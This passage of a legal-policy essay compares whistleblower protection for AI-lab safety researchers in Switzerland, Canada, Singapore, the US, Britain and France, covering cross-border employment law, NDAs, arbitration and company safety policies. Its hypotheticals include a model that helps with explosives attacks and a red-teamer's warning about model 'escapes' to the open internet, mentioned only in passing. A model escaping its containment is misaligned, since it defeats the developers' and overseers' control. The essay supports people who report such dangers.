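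Article 273 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) makes it a crime to give a trade secret to a foreign official agency, organisation or company. In 1973 Stanley Adams told the European Commission that his employer, the Basel drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, was breaking competition law. The Commission fined the company, but Commission officials inadvertently revealed Adams's identity, and a Swiss court convicted him of industrial espionage under Article 273. The European Court of Justice later ordered the Commission to pay half his losses. A researcher in Zurich who sends confidential test results to the EU's AI Office could face the same charge.

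In the explosives warning, the tester went straight to an agency without first reporting internally, but could argue, as in New York, that another internal report would have been pointless. If the agency is Swiss and the tester sent no more than it needed, a court might well accept this, and the tester would get a few months' pay. The red-teamer who gave the open-internet warning is in a better legal position because the duty of loyalty calls for reporting such concerns to a manager, even though the escapes broke no law. The company could not easily defend a dismissal for that report, but it could afford the compensation.

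### Canada: a criminal offence, and a patchwork

Canada's main frontier developer is Cohere in Toronto, and Montreal has a large research community around Mila, the institute Yoshua Bengio founded. A federal AI bill would have created duties that staff might have reported labs for breaching, but it lapsed in January 2025. Little has been written about how Canadian whistleblower law would apply to AI labs.

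Canada's only general federal protection for private-sector staff is section 425.1 of the Criminal Code. Under this section, it is a crime for an employer to punish or threaten an employee for giving information about an offence to someone whose duties include enforcing federal or provincial law. The employee must believe that the employer, or someone who works for it, has committed or is committing an offence. The section does not cover reports to managers, journalists or evaluators, or warnings about an offence that has not happened yet.

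A manager convicted under section 425.1 can go to prison for up to five years, but the section gives a dismissed employee no direct remedy. Police and prosecutors have to take up the case and prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer meant to retaliate or to silence the employee. They have rarely done so.

Saskatchewan and New Brunswick protect employees who report breaches of law. In *Merk* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Saskatchewan's statute, as it then stood, covered reports to the employer as well as to the police. Ontario and Quebec, where most of Canada's AI jobs are, have no equally broad statute for private companies. An Ontario employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason if it gives enough notice or pay, but Quebec's labour standards law requires good and sufficient cause to dismiss someone with two years' service.

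*La liberté d'expression au travail et l'obligation de loyauté du salarié* (Brunelle and Samson, 2005) found that Canadian courts usually treated public criticism of an employer as a breach of the employment contract, even though freedom of expression is a fundamental right. That article is two decades old, and judges have long recognised exceptions. In *Fraser* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a civil servant could be justified in publicly opposing government policies that endangered life, health or safety.

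Quebec also has an unusually helpful rule on trade secrets, article 1472 of its Civil Code. Someone who discloses a trade secret is not liable for the resulting loss if the general interest outweighed keeping it secret, in particular for reasons of public health or safety. A tester in Montreal could therefore rely on the danger alone, which the US immunity does not allow. The article is only a defence to a claim for damages and does not protect the tester from dismissal.

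Section 425.1 protects the tester's explosives warning only if it concerns an offence and goes to an agency that enforces the law. The best candidate for the offence may be common nuisance, which covers someone who endangers the public through an unlawful act or a failure to carry out a legal duty. In *Thornton* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who gave blood knowing that he had HIV, even though screening caught the donation and nobody was infected. A prosecutor might argue that a company that knowingly releases a dangerous model also commits common nuisance, but no court appears to have applied the offence to AI, and it's far from clear what legal duty the company would have broken. Section 425.1 does not protect the open-internet warning because the red-teamer told only a manager. In Ontario, the red-teamer would probably get only notice pay.

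### Singapore: no general statute

Singapore's frontier AI work is small but growing. Google DeepMind has a research team there, and a national programme adapts large models to South-East Asian languages. No general statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, though a few laws cover particular subjects. The Prevention of Corruption Act conceals the identity of people who report bribery, and the Workplace Safety and Health Act protects workers who help the authorities with workplace dangers, but neither naturally covers reports about a dangerous AI model.

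In Singapore, anyone who knows that someone intends to commit one of a list of serious crimes, including murder, must tell the police unless they have a reasonable excuse. This duty would apply to a tester who saw a real user planning an attack, but probably not to one who knew only that a model could help some future attacker.

Dismissal law offers little help. An employee can complain of wrongful dismissal, but the official guidelines presume that a dismissal with notice and no stated reason is not wrongful. An employer can therefore reduce its risk by giving no reason. Giving a false reason is riskier, because the dismissal is wrongful if the reason is proved false.

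In confidentiality cases, Singapore's courts favour employers more than English courts traditionally did. In *I-Admin v Hong Ying Ting* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that once a company shows that someone took or used its confidential information without permission, that person must prove that their conscience was clear. A whistleblower who sent evidence to the police could probably do so. They could also cite English decisions on disclosure in the public interest, which Singapore's judges often consider but need not follow. There appears to be no reported case about an AI worker, even though English-language legal sources are plentiful in Singapore.

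The tester in the explosives warning would therefore have a fair defence if the company sued over the confidential report, but almost no protection if it dismissed them with notice. The red-teamer in the open-internet warning has disclosed nothing outside the company, so the company has no secrecy claim. It can still dismiss the red-teamer with notice, and the red-teamer would have little basis for a challenge unless the company gave a false reason.

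## How a lab with offices in several countries can affect which law applies

Frontier developers often have safety staff in several countries, and staff members who raise the same warning about the same alarming test result may have very different legal protection.

A fictional company has its headquarters in San Francisco and research offices in London, Paris and Zurich. A safety researcher at each of the four sites reads the same report, showing that a model due for release gives substantial help with attacks using conventional explosives. All four email the same vice-president in San Francisco to say the release should not go ahead. A month later, the company dismisses them.

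The law that protects each researcher depends largely on where they work, which company in the group employs them, and what their contract says about governing law and courts. Suppose the parent company employs the San Francisco researcher and local subsidiaries employ the others.

| Researcher | Main law | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | California | Probably none, because no law forbids the release and SB 53 leaves out conventional explosives |
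| London | Britain | Good, because the email reports a danger to health or safety |
| Paris | France | Fair, because the danger threatens the general interest, though the company may object that an email bypassed its official channel |
| Zurich | Switzerland | A court could call the dismissal abusive, but could award at most six months' pay |

### American law rarely protects staff abroad

Suppose the company is listed in New York and had told investors that it would never release such a model. The San Francisco researcher could then report a suspected fraud and bring a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal law that protects staff of listed companies. The three overseas researchers probably could not, even though an American executive decided to dismiss them.

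A law may not have *extraterritorial reach*, meaning it may not protect workers or bind employers outside the jurisdiction that enacted it. US courts presume that a federal statute has no such reach unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If Congress has not, the court determines what the provision mainly addresses and whether that took place in the United States.

In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test to a lawyer at Morgan Stanley's Hong Kong subsidiary. Christopher Garvey had told superiors in New York about suspected breaches of US securities law and had flown there to help the company investigate. He resigned in 2016 after what he described as a pay cut and a blunt recommendation to find another job. The court held that the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley focuses on the employment relationship, and Garvey's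 was in Hong Kong, so it made no difference that the alleged fraud affected American markets.

The job in *Daramola v. Oracle America* (FindLaw) looks even more like modern AI work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on the case in 2024. Tayo Daramola worked remotely from Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, managing a software project for colleges in Texas, Utah and Washington. He had American supervisors and used Oracle's American servers. After he reported suspected fraud to Oracle America and the SEC, he lost his role on the project. The court decided that his employment was Canadian and that logging in to a server in the United States did not make his work domestic. A Zurich researcher who spends all day testing models on American computers would likewise be treated as employed outside the United States.

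Both courts said that an overseas employee's relationship with the American parent might sometimes be "so intertwined" that US law applies. A researcher whom the parent employs directly and posts to London for a year would have a better argument than Daramola did, but neither court described a case that would succeed.

Dodd-Frank's protection for people who report to the SEC has similar limits. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the Act did not protect a resident of Taiwan who worked for the Chinese subsidiary of a German company listed in New York (Justia, *Liu v. Siemens AG*, 2014). He had pointed out that the SEC's rules let people abroad collect rewards for information, but this did not persuade the court, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014).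 A month after the ruling, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to someone living abroad. A researcher in Zurich could therefore earn a reward for telling the SEC that their company had deceived investors, yet have no American claim if the company dismissed them for it.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, has a similar limit. Daramola also sued under it, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed that claim because California presumes that its statutes do not apply to events outside the state. SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not mention staff abroad. Gantt describes it as covering California-based employees, and a court would probably read it the same way.

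Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* agrees with the court's reading of the statute in *Garvey* but calls the result a significant gap, because lawbreaking abroad can hurt investors just as much. The same gap matters for AI safety, because a dangerous model that staff tested in London can injure people in Ohio. Congress has expressly applied one law abroad, the criminal ban on retaliating against people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence, although only prosecutors can use it. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, appears to have no such wording, so courts would probably confine it to staff in the United States, though Congress could change that by adding a sentence to the bill.

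### British protection depends on where the researcher works

The London researcher can use British law because they work in Britain. The Employment Rights Act does not set a geographical limit, but the UK Supreme Court has said judges must imply one. The leading case is *Lawson v Serco* (2006), which, according to the Law Society of Scotland, identified three groups the Act can cover: people who work in Great Britain when they lose their jobs, people who are based there but often travel, and a few expatriates.

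A lab cannot avoid the *Employment Rights Act 1996* by choosing California law in a London employee's contract, because section 204 makes the contract's governing law "immaterial" to the rights the Act grants.

A lab's British headquarters is not enough to bring staff who live and work elsewhere under British whistleblowing law. In *Mr A C Smania v Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), an Italian banker working in Singapore said that his London-based bank had dismissed him for reporting financial malpractice. His lawyer argued for a looser test of whether British law applied, because the British public had an interest in hearing the warning. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected the argument because it would have protected whistleblowers anywhere in the world whose employer had a base in Britain. A Google DeepMind researcher who lives and works in Zurich would therefore need much more than the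 lab's London headquarters to claim under British law. A researcher who lived in London and commuted to Zurich would find it easier to show that British law applied.

The London researcher's employer is a separate company from the American parent, where the vice-president works, so the researcher has not, strictly speaking, written to their own employer. But the Act also protects a report to another person or company if the worker reasonably believes that the problem is mainly the recipient's conduct or legal responsibility. Since the parent built the model, the email should qualify.

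The London researcher would do better to sue the British subsidiary than the vice-president personally, because the Act allows claims against another worker of the same employer, and the vice-president has a different employer. Even a shared employer may not be enough. In the Court of Appeal's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office & Ors v Bamieh* (2019), a British prosecutor on secondment in Kosovo tried to sue two colleagues there who also worked for the Foreign Office. Trowers & Hamlins' *Whistleblower could not bring detriment claims against overseas colleagues* reports that she lost on this point.

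### What a contract can change in Paris, Zurich and San Francisco

For staff in Paris, the main rule on which country's law governs an employment contract is Article 8 of the EU's Rome I Regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database). The employer and employee can choose a law, but their choice cannot remove any protection that they could not have waived by agreement under the law that would otherwise apply. That is normally the law of the country where the employee habitually works, even during a temporary posting elsewhere. Britain kept its own version after Brexit, *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008).

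If a Paris researcher's contract specified California law, the researcher would still keep France's mandatory whistleblower protection. They would probably not gain California's as well, because section 1102.5 has a territorial limit that a contract cannot change.

The place where a dispute is heard also matters, because a court in another country might not apply Article 8. Rome I does not cover agreements about courts or arbitration. A separate EU regulation lets employees sue where they habitually work, even if the employer is American, and generally lets employers sue employees only in the EU country where the employee lives. A clause in the original contract cannot take away these protections.

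Switzerland is outside both regulations. Swiss law normally applies to people who work in Switzerland, but an employment contract may instead choose the law of the country where the employer has its seat. If the employer is a Swiss subsidiary, that is still Swiss law. If the American parent employed the Zurich researcher directly, the contract could choose California law. The researcher might lose Swiss protection from abusive dismissal without gaining protection under California's whistleblower statutes. A Swiss court could still apply any Swiss rules it considered essential, but the researcher could not be sure that it would.

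Public.Law's *Labor Code section 925* bars employers from requiring someone who primarily lives and works in California to agree, as a condition of employment, to take a California claim to another state or country or to give up the protection of California law. The employee can cancel such a clause and have the case heard in California.

Section 925 has an exception that may affect highly paid researchers. According to SHRM, an association for human resources managers, the section protects employees who had no lawyer when they made the agreement. An AI researcher who hires a lawyer to negotiate a multimillion-dollar pay package could lose this protection if the lawyer also negotiates the clause on courts or governing law. Section 925 also creates no whistleblower rights. It lets the San Francisco researcher keep California law, which in this example does not protect the warning.

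### Where safety teams sit and who learns of an incident

A company can change its staff's legal protection by moving a safety team to another country. If it moved a team from London to Zurich, the compensation researchers could receive for retaliatory dismissal would go from potentially unlimited to a maximum of six months' pay. Frontier developers have research staff in both cities, but no public evidence shows that one has moved a safety team to weaken the team's legal rights. Employment law limits forced moves, since an employer usually needs the employee's consent or a contract clause allowing the move. Moving someone as punishment for a protected report can also be retaliation.

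A company can also decide which offices receive reports of dangerous test results. If only San Francisco staff had seen the explosives result, nobody with British or French protection could have reported it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to information about its algorithms and new products for fear of corporate espionage. The newspaper did not suggest that OpenAI had hidden safety incidents from staff in particular countries.

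Few laws restrict a lab's ability to limit which tests its safety researchers can see. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require companies to report certain incidents to officials, but neither entitles every safety researcher to see every test. An employer that cut off one researcher's access after a protected report could face a retaliation claim. A general policy that limits access from the start is much harder to challenge, and it may also protect weapon-related details or model weights from theft.

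### One NDA and one parent company's shares

To simplify administration, the company could give all four researchers the same NDA, written under California law, that bans disclosure to anyone outside the group. There appears to be no public example of a frontier developer using such a contract to silence safety staff abroad. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers show that a lab can use very restrictive terms, but they do not show that its staff in every country received them.

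A lab's American NDA could not lawfully block a protected report in London, Paris or San Francisco, but a researcher in London may still believe that it forbids calling a British regulator. A notice telling staff what they may report in each country would be an inexpensive remedy.

Parent-company shares create a more difficult problem. American technology groups, including Alphabet and Meta, grant these shares to staff abroad under documents typically governed by US law. However, such grants are also an ordinary way to let staff everywhere share in the company's growth.

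A court can limit the parent company's choice of forum, as the Court of Appeal in London did in *Petter v EMC* (2015). An employee in England held stock awards from his employer's American parent under an agreement that sent disputes to Massachusetts. After he left for a competitor, the parent sued in Massachusetts over whether it could cancel the awards. The court ordered the parent to stop the lawsuit because the rule that an employer must sue an employee in the employee's home country also covered the stock agreement. Britain kept a similar rule after Brexit.

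That helps only if the parent sues. A company can cancel unvested shares without going to court, so the employee usually has to start the case. The London researcher could claim the lost shares as part of the loss from an unlawful dismissal, and the Employment Rights Act voids contract terms that would exclude the claim. In Zurich, compensation is capped at six months' pay, which could leave most of a large shareholding uncompensated.

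### Arbitration and trade secret suits

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court, and the proceedings are often confidential. In March 2025, Meta, which develops AI, obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting her critical memoir. Meta relied on a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. The memoir was about the company's conduct and its dealings with China, not AI safety, so the case shows what such a clause can do but not how a lab would treat a safety warning. In 2019, by contrast, Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate disputes.

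Federal law bans advance agreements to arbitrate Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims, as the D.C. Circuit notes. Claims under section 1102.5 can generally go to arbitration, but section 925 usually keeps a San Francisco employee's case in California and under California law. An arbitration clause cannot stop the London researcher from going to an employment tribunal, and French courts do not enforce such clauses against employees who object. Swiss law allows arbitration more readily in international disputes, which is another reason for the Zurich researcher to check who the employer is.

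A company might also sue for trade secret theft in a country where the employee does not work, though this does not appear to have happened over an AI safety warning. When xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in 2025, it alleged that he had taken secrets before joining OpenAI, and it filed the case in California, where he had worked.

American law favors the company when the conduct occurs abroad. The federal trade secret statute expressly covers conduct abroad if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States, or if the person responsible is a US citizen or permanent resident. Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection has no such wording. If the London researcher copied test results from a server in California and sent them to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a US court might be able to hear the company's trade secret claim but not the researcher's whistleblower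 claim.

The researcher might also lack the American immunity for confidential reports, because it covers reports to "federal, state or local" officials, which most naturally means officials in the United States. The researcher could still ask an English court to stop the foreign lawsuit, as Petter did. For EU staff, the EU rules on which courts can hear a case would help against a suit in another EU country but would not bind a judge in California. Sending a short account of the danger, without the test logs, would reduce the risk everywhere.

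### Notice periods, non-competes and visas

A *non-compete clause* stops someone from working for a rival for a period after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used these clauses for some staff in Britain, for up to a year, and that some received pay while they waited. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively because its work was sensitive. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, said DeepMind staff regularly asked him how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

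These reports document a restriction on changing jobs, not an attempt to stop safety warnings. A non-compete does not forbid reporting to a regulator, and it usually leaves a researcher free to join a university or a government institute. But someone who expects to lose their job after giving a warning may keep quiet if a non-compete bars them from the best alternative employers for a year. A long paid notice period can make it easier to speak up, because it gives the employee an income while they look for work or a lawyer.

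The law differs sharply between the four offices:

- California voids almost all non-competes for employees.
- English courts enforce a clause only if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. An employer that dismisses someone in serious breach of contract generally loses the right to rely on it.
- In France, the employer must pay for the period of restriction.
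- In Switzerland, the clause lapses if the employer dismisses the employee without a justified reason.

The British government began consulting in November 2025 on whether to limit or ban non-competes. A ban would make it easier for the London researcher to find another job after a dismissal, but it would not change which warnings the law protects.

Staff who need a work visa can lose their right to stay in the country along with their job. Labs sponsor foreign staff, but no public case appears to show a lab using a visa to punish someone for raising an AI safety concern. In the United States, workers on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. British authorities often give sponsored workers a similar period. EU citizens in Paris do not need a sponsor, and those in Zurich have much more freedom to change employers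 than most non-Europeans do.

A retaliation case can easily last longer than the 60-day grace period, so a worker may have to pursue it from another country. Ganz and Koch recommend letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour they disclosed took place. That would help workers who report misconduct, but lawmakers would need to word the rule to cover reports of dangers as well. SB 53 allows an early court order restoring the worker's job, which could also help if it came before the grace period ended.

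### Why an office abroad is weak evidence of intent

Taxes, time zones, customers and the supply of researchers are simpler explanations for where companies open offices than a wish to avoid whistleblower law. DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010, four years before Google bought it. When OpenAI announced its Zurich office in December 2024, it also said it had hired three researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind in that city.

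The office locations are also hard to reconcile with a plan to weaken protection. Staff who warn about a danger that breaks no law have better rights in London and Paris than in San Francisco, so a company that chose locations mainly to avoid whistleblower claims would have little reason to hire in either city. Proving intent would require more specific evidence, such as a message proposing to move a team because its members had been talking to regulators.

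A company can also remove most of these differences voluntarily. Article 8 of Rome I limits only contract terms that take protection away, so an employer can offer more. Our fictional company could promise in all four researchers' employment contracts that it will not punish a reasonable warning about a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

### What the companies have promised

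Most of the policies frontier developers have published contain no such promise. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, and in its 2025 safety framework it invites any employee to use that policy to report a breach of the framework. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy.

Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind, forbids retaliation against staff who report a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. Meta's code protects good-faith reports of suspected violations. Both codes could cover reports of conduct that is lawful but breaks a company rule, though neither clearly covers reports of a danger that managers created while following every rule.

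xAI's 2025 risk management framework came closest to danger-based protection. It said that employees had whistleblower protections that let them raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. But a company could argue that a threat is not imminent until someone is planning to use the model in an attack.

A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic might have struggled to use the explosives result to show that releasing the model broke the company's framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's 2024 policy also gave no specific threshold for conventional explosives.

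Vague wording makes breaches harder to identify, even for the listed risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left companies wide discretion over important decisions, and some commitments were weaker in later versions. The scores measure what companies wrote, so actual practice could be better or worse.

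AIWI, which Koch directs, runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies. When it began in 2025, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Job applicants can use published policies to compare employers, and outsiders can use them to spot gaps. A published policy cannot show whether staff trust it, so AIWI also wants companies to publish evidence of how well their whistleblowing systems work. OpenAI's policy, for example, did not help outsiders tell why the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

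Staff may find it hard to enforce a promise made in a company policy. In California, an employee can sometimes argue that the policy became part of the employment contract, but a signed statement that the job is "at will" often defeats this argument. An English court can award damages if the policy is part of the contract, though for a dismissal it may award little more than pay for the notice period. French and Swiss employees could cite the policy as evidence that their dismissal was unjustified or abusive, but the Swiss limit on compensation would still apply.

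California's SB 53 may give more force to a company's promise not to retaliate against staff. If a large developer includes that promise in its published safety framework, breaking it could violate the developer's duty under SB 53 to follow the framework. California's Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the company dismissed a researcher in Zurich. A court might decide that the law does not reach a dismissal abroad, and any penalty would go to the state rather than the researcher.

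A company could strengthen its promise to protect staff who raise safety concerns by having both the parent and the local subsidiary sign it. The agreement could name the officials and outside evaluators whom staff may approach, require the company to replace lost pay and shares if it breaks the promise, and let each researcher sue where they work. A researcher in Zurich would have a contractual claim to shares that Swiss whistleblower law might never replace, and a researcher in San Francisco would be protected for a warning that California's statutes don't cover.
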